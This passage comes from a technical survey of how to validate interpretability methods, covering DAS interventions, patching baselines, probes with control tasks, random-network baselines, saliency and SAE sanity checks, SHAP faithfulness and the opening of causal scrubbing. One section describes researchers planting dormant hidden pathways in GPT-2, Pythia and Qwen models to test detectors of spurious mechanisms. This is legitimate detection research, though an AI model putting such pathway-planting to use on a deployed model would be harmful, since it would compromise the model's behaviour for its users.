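That warning is fair for weak preferences, but IOI prompts start with a strong one. The average logit difference of about 3.3 means that the model favours the right name by 27 to 1. Removing 46.7% of this difference still leaves odds of about 6 to 1. The reply's own experiments also show that IIA can miss real contributions. When Wu and colleagues trained DAS on each layer-8 head separately, every head had an IIA of 0%, including two of the S-Inhibition Heads that write the position signal.

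Their criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. That experiment trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Success therefore shows only that some direction can replace one answer with another, not where the model stores facts. The IOI experiment does not have this problem, because its test sentences used new names, objects and places, and a new template.

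The two groups agree on most of the measurements but disagree on what they mean. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as interesting evidence of latent causal structure. A direction that works only through a dormant pathway can support the claim that changing the direction changes the behaviour, but not the stronger claim that the model ordinarily uses that direction.

Whether the direction is illusory at all is harder to settle. Rotating the toy network's coordinates makes the illusory direction the one that carries the signal, and splits the original signal into other directions. Makelov and colleagues accept this, and defend their reading of GPT-2 by treating attention heads and MLPs as separate units with different functions. Someone who rejects those boundaries has less reason to call the direction illusory.

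### How a part can exceed the whole

In the preprint *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) examine how patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it. In the residual stream, patching the DAS direction removed 140.7% of the logit difference, while patching the entire activation removed 123.6%. They use whole-state patching as a reference because it requires no training and transfers everything the network computed at that location.

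Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the difference between the two activations, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output metric, which describes how the metric responds to small changes in the activation. To first order, meaning that the later layers are treated as linear, patching along $d$ has the effect

$$e(d) = (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta)$$

and patching the entire activation has the effect $w^\top\Delta$. For a full set of perpendicular directions $d_1, \dots, d_n$,

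$$e(d_1) + \dots + e(d_n) = w^\top\Delta$$

A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining directions together move the output in the opposite direction. In the two-coordinate example, the diagonals contribute 1 and −1, so the whole contributes 0. The equation is exact there because the output is linear, but in a real network it is an approximation that leaves out interaction effects.

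The excess can also arise in places that the network uses. Suppose $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Whole-state patching has an effect of 1, as does patching along the first coordinate, where the inputs differ. Patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the direction perpendicular to that one has an effect of −0.207. The best-scoring direction describes the difference between the inputs less accurately than the first coordinate does, but it scores higher because it is closer to $w$, the direction that the output depends on.

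If $\theta$ is the angle between $\Delta$ and $w$, and whole-state patching has a positive effect, the largest possible ratio to that effect is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this angle at the last activation before the output, using the average change and the average gradient on tasks that always contrast the same two answers. The median angle was 79.7°, which gives a ratio of about 3.3 under the formula. Large excesses can therefore occur even when the network has no hidden pathway.

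### Changing only the training objective

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable. The loss therefore rewards a larger effect even when the patched network already favours that answer as strongly as it does on the source input.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the consequences on 90 tasks and 14 models ranging from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They started with the last activation before the output, where copying the entire activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. They call this the total effect. DAS with cross-entropy produced a larger effect in 1,103 of 1,168 model-task combinations. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model.

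They then trained from the same starting directions with a squared error that penalised any departure from the total effect. The learned effect was now typically within 3% of the total effect. This is expected when the total effect is the training target, but it means that the size of a learned effect depends heavily on the objective the researcher chooses. It doesn't show that the network uses the squared-error direction.

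Whole-state patching usually has a smaller effect earlier in the network, because information can also reach the output from other positions. In six models with up to a billion parameters, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect.

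The choice of target also matters. Interventions trained with a squared error to match the total effect still had larger effects than whole-state patching at most places, because a single word at a single layer often carries only a fraction of the total effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the target to the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, most of the excess disappeared.

Much of the excess came from changes in attention. In a film review containing "I cherished it", copying the entire activation at "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B produced about 10% of the total effect, while intervening along the DAS direction produced 86%. Fixing all later attention patterns to those of the base run removed 89% of the DAS effect. The DAS intervention had made later heads attend more to "cherished", which copying the entire activation hardly did.

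### What this changes about published results

CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammar tasks by Arora and colleagues, ranks methods by how strongly their interventions change the output. The median ratio of DAS's score to that of whole-state patching ranged from 2.1 to 3.1 across the published model sizes. Cross-entropy training rewards DAS for producing such an excess, so its lead is not evidence that it locates variables more accurately.

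Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that CausalGym's code swaps the token positions of the base and source inputs, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. The bug does not explain DAS's lead. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 published comparisons, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the 19 affected tasks with corrected code at five model sizes, and DAS still came first at all five.

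Another published score above 100% is less certain. Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that a direction for sentiment in Pythia-1.4B scored 109.8%, at a location where patching the whole activation scores exactly 100%. The direction scored 114.7% in the rerun, but the 95% interval ran from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the measurement is too noisy to establish that the direction has a larger effect than the whole activation.

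An accuracy metric such as IIA can fail to show an excess. If both interventions give the predicted answer on every pair, both score 100%, even if one moves the logits three times as far as the other.

### The three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned effect with whole-state patching at the same place:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching, with its uncertainty. Because a place may matter only in combination with another, also measure how much it adds when patched together with one other part of the sentence, and use whichever effect was larger on the training pairs.
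2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training selected, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the place.
3. If the reference is not clearly above zero, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the place.

They also recommend repeating the learned intervention with attention frozen. The table shows some of their results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, with effects as multiples of the total effect. The last row comes from a different sentence, "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very".

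| Place | DAS | Whole-state reference | Ratio | Share of DAS effect removed by freezing attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Last activation before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | – | 12% |

The check takes at most five patched runs per test pair and no training. However, it can measure the size of an effect but not identify its mechanism. The illusory direction in the toy network has the same effect as whole-state patching, so it would pass with a ratio of 1. The residual direction for IOI has a ratio above 1, although there is good evidence that the model uses something close to it.

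A reference near zero is ambiguous too. Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that cancelling signals do not explain the learned effects at such places, because the output receives only the net effect. That is true of the output, but two real mechanisms could still cancel inside the activation. Step 3 allows for this, since it withdraws the evidence for use without concluding that the place is unused.

### Non-linear alignment maps

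DAS can only rotate an activation's coordinates before choosing which ones to copy. Other methods use a more flexible alignment map, a function that translates activations into the variables of a causal model and back. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that a match between network and causal model becomes meaningless if the map has no limits, because a sufficiently flexible map can align any network with any algorithm.

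In an invented example, a network receives two bits, $a$ and $b$, and answers yes if they are equal. By a certain layer, it has reduced the bits to one number, and later layers only check whether that number is positive.

| Input $(a, b)$ | Activation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −2 | No |
| (1, 0) | −1 | No |
| (0, 0) | 1 | Yes |
| (1, 1) | 2 | Yes |

The network has already compared $a$ and $b$ by this layer. Suppose a researcher claims that the layer stores $a$ and $b$ separately and that later layers compare them. The researcher uses the table as a non-linear map and copies $a$ from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0). The map converts the base activation, 1, into (0, 0), replaces $a$ to get (1, 0), and converts this back into −1. The network outputs "no", as it should if the claim were true. Every other swap also gives the expected output, so the IIA is 100%.

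The false claim passes because the map itself compares the bits. It assigns a negative number to unequal bits, so the network only has to detect the sign. A linear map could not do this with a single number. Copying the whole number would give 2, and the network would output yes. Looking for unusual activations would not reveal the problem, since the network produces all four numbers on ordinary inputs.

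Researchers therefore should choose the kind of map they allow before seeing the scores, and have a reason for the choice. Tests on new inputs help detect a map that has memorised the training pairs, but a map that has learned a general rule for the task can also pass them. Searching for the same variable in a network with random weights is a useful control. CausalGym found that even DAS has causal effects in a newly initialised network, so restricting the map to linear directions is not enough.

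A limit can also be too strict. A straight direction can miss part of a variable that lies along a curve, as the means of number lists did in Llama's activations.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

A learned patch can also produce an activation that never occurs on ordinary inputs, such as (0, 1) in the two-coordinate example. Ordinary patching and SAE reconstructions can do the same. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026), Grant and colleagues (2026) consider this divergence from ordinary activations harmless if it lies in directions that later computation ignores, and harmful, or "pernicious", if it activates a hidden pathway that produces the expected behaviour in a way the model normally never does.

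Distance alone does not distinguish these cases. In the two-coordinate example, the ordinary activations are (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Moving the activation to (4, 0) puts it 3 units from the nearest ordinary one without changing the output, while moving it to (1, 0.5) puts it only half a unit away but changes the output from 0 to 0.5. Grant and colleagues proposed a training loss that reduces divergence overall, but left open how to detect harmful divergence.

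### Planting hidden pathways

Liu and Chen needed interventions with known mechanisms to test detectors, so they added hidden pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. One task was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject ("are" after "The keys near the cabinet"). The other was choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

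Each pathway unit reads the input to an MLP in a later layer than the intervention. Its activity is

$$a(x) = \max(0,\; u^\top x - b)$$

where $x$ is that input, $u$ is a direction, and the threshold $b$ lies above the highest value of $u^\top x$ on any benchmark prompt. If the highest value is 2.0 and the threshold is 2.3, the unit is silent on every prompt. An intervention that pushes the value to 3.3 gives it an activity of 1, which changes the scores of the possible answers.

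The pathways took four forms. Some used new units, some drove one existing neuron, and some spread their signal over 64 neurons. The hardest version spread the signal over 128 neurons and kept each one within its natural range, so only the combination of values was unusual.

Turning the pathways off then shows whether an intervention needed them. An intervention is a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the expected answer but the answer flips when the pathways are off. Liu and Chen collected about 1.4 million interventions this way, including whole-state patches, DAS, and steering with average differences.

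Two common distance measures were poor at identifying wrong-mechanism successes. One is the distance to the nearest natural activation, and the other is the distance to the local surface on which natural activations lie. On the pronoun task, their AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance, so wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that this is because a small push can trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the normal mechanism often takes a larger one. On verb agreement, neither measure's AUROC exceeded 0.62.

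### Testing downstream

The alternative that Liu and Chen propose looks at what happens after the intervention. They first record the natural range of every later MLP neuron at the final position, separately for each answer. They then repeat the intervention while clamping these neurons to the range for the answer it produced. If the answer depended on unusual activity, much of the logit difference should disappear. The score, called hidden-pathway contribution, is

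$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \text{sign}(L)\,(L - L_\text{clamped})\big)}{\text{typical } |L| \text{ on natural prompts}}$$

where $L$ is the logit difference after the intervention. If clamping reduces it from 4 to 1 and a typical value is 3, the score is 1.

Clamping detected the first three kinds of pathway well, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00. This is almost guaranteed for new units. They are always inactive on natural prompts, so clamping turns them off, and the definition of a wrong-mechanism success involves turning them off in much the same way. Liu and Chen therefore treat these results as a sanity check.

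When every neuron stayed within its range, the AUROC dropped to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A modified test, which first moves each layer's activations towards combinations seen in natural runs, raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 for both Pythia models and for Qwen on verb agreement, but Qwen on pronouns stayed near chance, at 0.48. Combinations of individually ordinary values remain an open problem.

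### Does DAS seek out hidden pathways?

On the pronoun task, when DAS was trained on a model with one of the three easily detected kinds of pathway, that pathway supplied more than half of the logit difference in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. On verb agreement, the share was at most 7% for GPT-2 small but reached 76% for Qwen. These results show that DAS often uses an easy shortcut when one exists, but not how often such shortcuts exist, because Liu and Chen chose how strongly each pathway affects the answer.

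They also stopped DAS from using either the direction it had found in the unmodified model or the 32 directions in which activations varied most. On the pronoun task, DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples with the easily detected pathways, and most of these successes came from those pathways. A search that excludes the model's normal mechanism can therefore report a "mechanism" the model never uses.

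In GPT-2 small, penalising unusual downstream activity during training reduced reliance on the easily detected pathways. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that relied mainly on them fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But a penalty cannot create a valid alternative to these pathways. When DAS could not use its usual directions, at least 92% of its remaining successes still relied on them.

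### How common is it in unmodified models?

The problem rarely appeared without planted pathways. In all four models, at most 0.8% of successes with ordinary patching, steering with average differences, or standard DAS had an HPC score above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical logit difference.

Restricted searches were also usually clean. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples when it could not use its original direction or the one in which activations varied most. None of these 2,232 successes had a score above 1. The model probably stores the variable in more than one direction, so a second successful direction is not always a false one.

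Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. Under the same restriction, 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement and 10 of 71 on pronouns scored above 1. All came from interventions at the final token in layer 20. Liu and Chen call these successes only candidates, because nobody knows the right mechanism and later layers may react to the clamping itself.

The low rates are reassuring only for pathways that the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual neurons left their natural range, but at most 2.6% when they stayed within it. Clamping also covers only MLP neurons at the final position, so it can miss pathways that run through attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that freezing attention removed 75% of the combined DAS effect at the places where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Learned interventions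 could therefore often change the output by a route that the network hardly uses, even though unusual MLP activity is nearly absent.

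## What can scores computed without an intervention show?

For many common interpretability scores, researchers record a network's activations or gradients without changing them, fit a classifier or an SAE to them, and score the result. This can't put the network in a state it never enters by itself, but it also can't show that the network uses what they found. In the two-coordinate example of a DAS illusion, a classifier could tell the inputs apart perfectly from the first coordinate, which no later part of the network uses.

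### Probes and control tasks

A probe's accuracy is the share of new examples for which it correctly predicts a property from the activations. High accuracy shows that this kind of probe can decode the property, but the probe may have learned to infer it from other information in the activations. For example, a probe trained to label parts of speech could memorise that "walk" is usually a verb. It would then need the activation only to identify the word, not its role in the sentence.

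Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a control task. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the two steps: give every word in the vocabulary a random label, then relabel the whole corpus to match. If "walk" draws "adjective", it is an adjective everywhere. The language model can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

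$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose one probe scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control, and another scores 94% and 70%. The second is slightly less accurate but much more selective (a gap of 24 points compared with 5), so its accuracy is better evidence about the activations. On part-of-speech labels, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy.

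Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to control tasks because they give each word a single label, whereas in real language a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the control task is pure memorisation, so a probe can look selective just because it memorises badly.

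A probe can also look unselective because of the activations it reads. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74% on the control. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. The control's random labels depend on which word is present, so they are easier to learn from activations that identify words clearly.

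A control is most useful when it targets a specific shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by using position alone. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which keeps position informative but breaks the link to anything else in the state. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes must use some information besides position, but this doesn't show that the model relies on that information.

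### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis reported that some regions of its brain predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for testing many regions at once. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar problem, which such corrections only partly solve. They propose running each analysis on networks with random weights as well. With $B$ random networks, the p-value is

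$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one}}{B + 1}$$

They tried this with 100 random networks on three probing tasks. In the first, linear probes predicted whether a film review was positive from the average activation of BERT, an older Google language model. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. Random layers preserve a lot of information about which words they received, and words like "wonderful" and "awful" are often enough to classify a review. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its later layers did show an upward trend.

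On parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers scored higher than the random networks. Méloux and colleagues explain that much of this information is already in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the words before the first layer.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. Here the random networks kept the trained embeddings. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The final trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones. The difference was still about 25 standard deviations, because the unit is the spread among random networks, which can be tiny.

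Méloux and colleagues conclude that the model learns to encode location beyond what the embeddings contain. Establishing this requires the trained layers to beat the embeddings (45%) as well as the random layers (38%). A trained layer at 42% would beat the random layers but still be a worse source of location than the embeddings.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is meant to highlight the parts of an input that mattered for a prediction. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much a class's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Other versions multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, or change how the gradient passes back through the network. People often judged these maps by eye and trusted a map that highlighted the bird in a picture of a bird.

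In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. They randomised the weights of image classifiers layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, stayed the same however many layers were random. The Guided Backpropagation maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

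In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

Methods that multiply by the input can look convincing. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, where 0 is black.

| | Gradients | Gradients × pixel values |
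|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 3, −1, 2, −2 | 0, 0, 2, −2 |
| Random network | −1, 2, −2, 1 | 0, 0, −2, 1 |

Both maps highlight the last two pixels, because the product is zero wherever the image is black. Only the signs and exact sizes of the values depend on the network. In the experiments, such maps still showed the shape of the bird after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the correlation between the signed maps dropped to zero almost immediately.

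Whether Guided Backpropagation passes the sanity check depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects and trained networks to respond to different ones. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. When an image contains only one object, a good map and an uninformative one may highlight the same pixels, so a method could fail the original test unfairly. The paper also notes that passing is a weak requirement. The revised test gives no reason to prefer either method, since both passed, and nobody knows what the correct map looks like.

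### Reconstruction and sparsity

An SAE has no correct answer to compare with either, so researchers usually start with how well it rebuilds the activations and how few features it needs. The first score is the explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\text{average } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{average } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where $x$ is an activation, $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ the average activation. The second, called L0, is the average number of active features. Good scores mean that a few features at a time preserve most of the activation. But the activation (1, 1) can be one diagonal feature or the sum of two features along the axes, and reconstruction alone can't determine which description the network uses.

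In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the right dictionary size and sparsity.

When all features were equally common, three of the four explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%, so the task was possible. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real language models, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those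 of a real model, but Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic correlations to make recovery harder.

In real models, researchers can at least check whether two SAEs agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. TopK SAEs, which did best on artificial data, agreed less with each other in this test than SAEs of an older design. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as one useful way to split up the activations rather than a list of what the model uses.

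### Scoring a feature's description

Researchers also check whether people can understand the features. An SAE can have tens of thousands of them, so a language model usually does the checking. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description, such as "expressions of future deadlines". A second copy is given only the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The score is the share of passages it gets right, and guessing gives 0.5.

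This score measures how well a description predicts a feature's activity. A feature that fires only on the word "doctor" would get a nearly perfect score, whether or not any later layer responds to it.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked how high the scores get when the network has learned nothing. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised copies. Some copies had entirely random weights, and others kept only the trained embeddings. In a further control, each word received a new random vector every time it appeared, so no feature could track a particular word.

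For the largest model, the description scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. For the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower. Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which random networks did clearly worse, one on single-layer transformers and one on chess. The scores therefore fail to separate trained from random networks in some settings but not all.

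A random layer can look interpretable because it keeps the structure of its input. Suppose an activation is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists a few active features and the columns of $D$ are their directions. A random linear layer $W$ turns it into

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed but the same few features are active, so an SAE can still find a feature for "doctor". Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible cause. They also suggest that random networks may make their inputs sparser, and do not decide between the two explanations.

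Heap and colleagues did find one simple measurement that separated the trained models from the randomised ones, which was how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In the randomised models, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. However, spread alone is not a sign of abstraction, since it was also high in the control with random word vectors. Heap and colleagues claim only that an average description score can't establish that SAEs on trained models find anything of interest, not that the SAEs find nothing.

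### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, the decoder directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

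The table shows results from layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B. The explained variance comes from one SAE design (JumpReLU) and the editing score from another (BatchTopK).

| SAE | Explained variance | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Random directions | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

For causal editing, a trained mask selects which features to copy from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. This score uses interventions, but a causal test also needs a random baseline, because the mask can choose from 73,728 features and a random collection that large already contains many useful combinations.

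On these two scores, only the milder version of Korznikov and colleagues' baselines matches fully trained SAEs, although they write that their baselines do. Fully random directions and encoders did noticeably worse. The milder version's directions are not very random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. Unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions have a similarity close to zero, so these features could learn a great deal.

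The other two scores separated the SAEs less well. The average description score was 0.88 for the milder version and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The second score was the accuracy of a classifier that identified a concept, such as the topic of a news article, from the single most relevant feature. Accuracy was 0.70 with both random directions and full training. With so many features to choose from, one will often fit the concept by chance.

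### What a random baseline rules out

A random baseline shows how high a score would be without whatever the researcher randomised. Each of these experiments randomised something different, so an SAE could beat one baseline but not another. Heap and colleagues removed the transformer's training but still trained the SAE in full. Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained transformer and restricted what the SAE could learn. A control task keeps the model and its activations but replaces the labels.

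If the real score is no higher than the baseline, it isn't evidence that training produced the finding, though the finding may still be real. BERT may well represent sentiment beyond individual words, but accuracy on those reviews can't show that it does.

If the trained network scores clearly higher than the random networks, training affected what the researcher measured, but the model may still not use it. Suppose a network represents the writer's age much more clearly than random networks do, because age helps predict word choice, but a particular answer doesn't depend on age. A probe for age would score higher on this network than on any of the random ones, but changing the age signal wouldn't change that answer.

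Random baselines often take little compute. Méloux and colleagues point out that 20 random networks are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21.

### SHAP scores for SAE features

Attribution scores for features look more causal than a probe's accuracy, because they divide a prediction among its inputs. SHAP does this with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a result among those who contributed to it. For a linear probe, the contribution of feature $j$ on one example is

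$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $x_j$ the feature's activation and $\mu_j$ its average over a set of background examples. With a weight of 2, an activation of 3 and an average of 1, the feature contributes 4.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether such scores predict what a feature does in the language model. They trained a linear probe and a small MLP probe to predict the sentiment of film reviews from SAE features in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They used SHAP and two related methods to score each feature's contribution to the probe. They then changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful" at the end of the review.

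The baseline for each edit was a run that used the SAE's unedited reconstruction. Ablation set a feature's activation to zero, and steering increased it by an amount that depended on the feature's usual activity. The main test steered 116 features, one at a time, at the last token. The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects, with an asterisk where the correlation remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

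| Probe | Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| MLP | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| MLP | Integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| MLP | Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

SHAP weakly predicted how much a feature matters and did not predict whether it makes the output more positive or more negative. The paper counts four of eight linear tests as successes, but three of those successes are the same SHAP result, because all three attribution methods are identical for a linear probe. Without the duplicates, two of four tests succeeded.

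For the MLP probe, the three methods agreed much more with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, which is understandable because all three explain the same probe. SHAP can describe the probe perfectly and still be wrong about GPT-2 if the probe relies on features that GPT-2 ignores when choosing between the two words.

The SHAP scores may have failed to predict direction for a simpler reason. For the linear probe, a feature's overall SHAP score is its weight times the difference between two averages, one over 2,000 test reviews and one over 100 background reviews. Both sets are random samples of the same collection, so the difference should be close to zero. Its sign depends mostly on which 100 reviews the researchers drew. If a feature with a weight of 2 averages 1.00 on the test reviews and 1.05 on the background reviews, its score is −0.10. If the background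 average were 0.95, the score would be +0.10. The probe's weight does not have this problem, and it predicted the direction fairly well.

This also affects the paper's main positive finding. Xie and Al-Moubayed report that SHAP scores for a single review predict direction better than overall scores do, and conclude that averaging destroys the information. Among features active in the review, the correlations for single-review scores were 0.14 with the linear probe and 0.09 with the MLP, while those for overall scores were −0.31 and −0.44. The single-review scores were therefore weak too, and most of the gap comes from the overall scores' negative correlations. All 100 reviews in this test used the same overall scores, so one unlucky background sample could have affected all the results. Repeating the test with other backgrounds would show whether it did.

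Single-review scores also predicted the size of an effect much better than overall scores did, but only when the researchers included inactive features. Ablating an inactive feature does nothing, so a score can do well just by reflecting which features are active. Among active features, the overall scores did better for the MLP probe (0.37 compared with 0.08), and the difference for the linear probe was not significant.

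To create a check with known answers, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited the text, either deleting the only sentiment word in a sentence or adding a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral one. SHAP's AUROC for identifying the features whose activity changed was 0.79 for additions but only 0.52, close to chance, for deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that attribution detects the presence of an influence better than its absence. But position could also explain the gap, because the added sentiment word always came right before the end of the sentence, where they read the features, while a deleted word could be anywhere. Adding words in the middle of sentences would help distinguish the two explanations.

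### When these scores are enough

Steering each of the SAE's 32,768 features on 2,000 reviews would take more than 65 million runs of GPT-2. Collecting the activations needed for SHAP scores takes one run per review. Researchers who don't know which features to test need a way to draw up a shortlist that takes little compute, and Méloux and colleagues exempt this kind of exploratory work from their demands. However, features left off the shortlist never get a causal test. Because the correlation between SHAP scores and effects is about 0.26, a shortlist based on the scores would leave out many important features, so it makes sense to test some randomly chosen ones too.

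A probe used only for detection can rely on a signal that the model doesn't use. If a company wants to flag messages that contain personal data, it matters how many of them the probe catches, how many false alarms it raises, and whether it still works on new kinds of text. Comparing the probe with a simpler detector is more useful here than intervening on the model. In the sentiment study, the linear probe on SAE features classified 76% of reviews correctly, compared with 63% for a classifier that used only a list of sentiment words, so the activations added information beyond the word list.

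If the company wants to use the probe's direction to stop the model from revealing personal data, it needs different evidence. Intervening on the direction may have no effect, or it may change other behaviour, as steering vectors sometimes do. The probe's accuracy would not predict either outcome.

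## How should a causal claim be tested from start to finish?

An explanation of a model's behaviour usually combines several claims, for example that one component detects a property of the input, another passes it on, and nothing else matters. Each claim can pass its own test even if the combined explanation is wrong. *Causal Scrubbing*, a method that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022, tests all the claims at once by swapping as many activations as the hypothesis allows. The circuits of Gao and colleagues did not fully meet this standard.

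### Causal scrubbing step by step

The researcher first draws the hypothesis as a diagram of simple computations and states which part of the network performs each one. Under the hypothesis, anything the diagram leaves out does not matter.

In Redwood Research's example, a network receives three numbers. Component A supposedly checks whether the first number is above 3, and component B does the same for the second. Component D says yes if at least one of them is. D also receives input from component C, but under the hypothesis neither C nor the third number matters. One round of scrubbing could go as follows:

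1. The researcher draws a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), on which D should be "yes".
2. D's activation may come from any input on which D is also "yes". Suppose the researcher draws (8, 0, 4), on which A is "yes" and B is "no".
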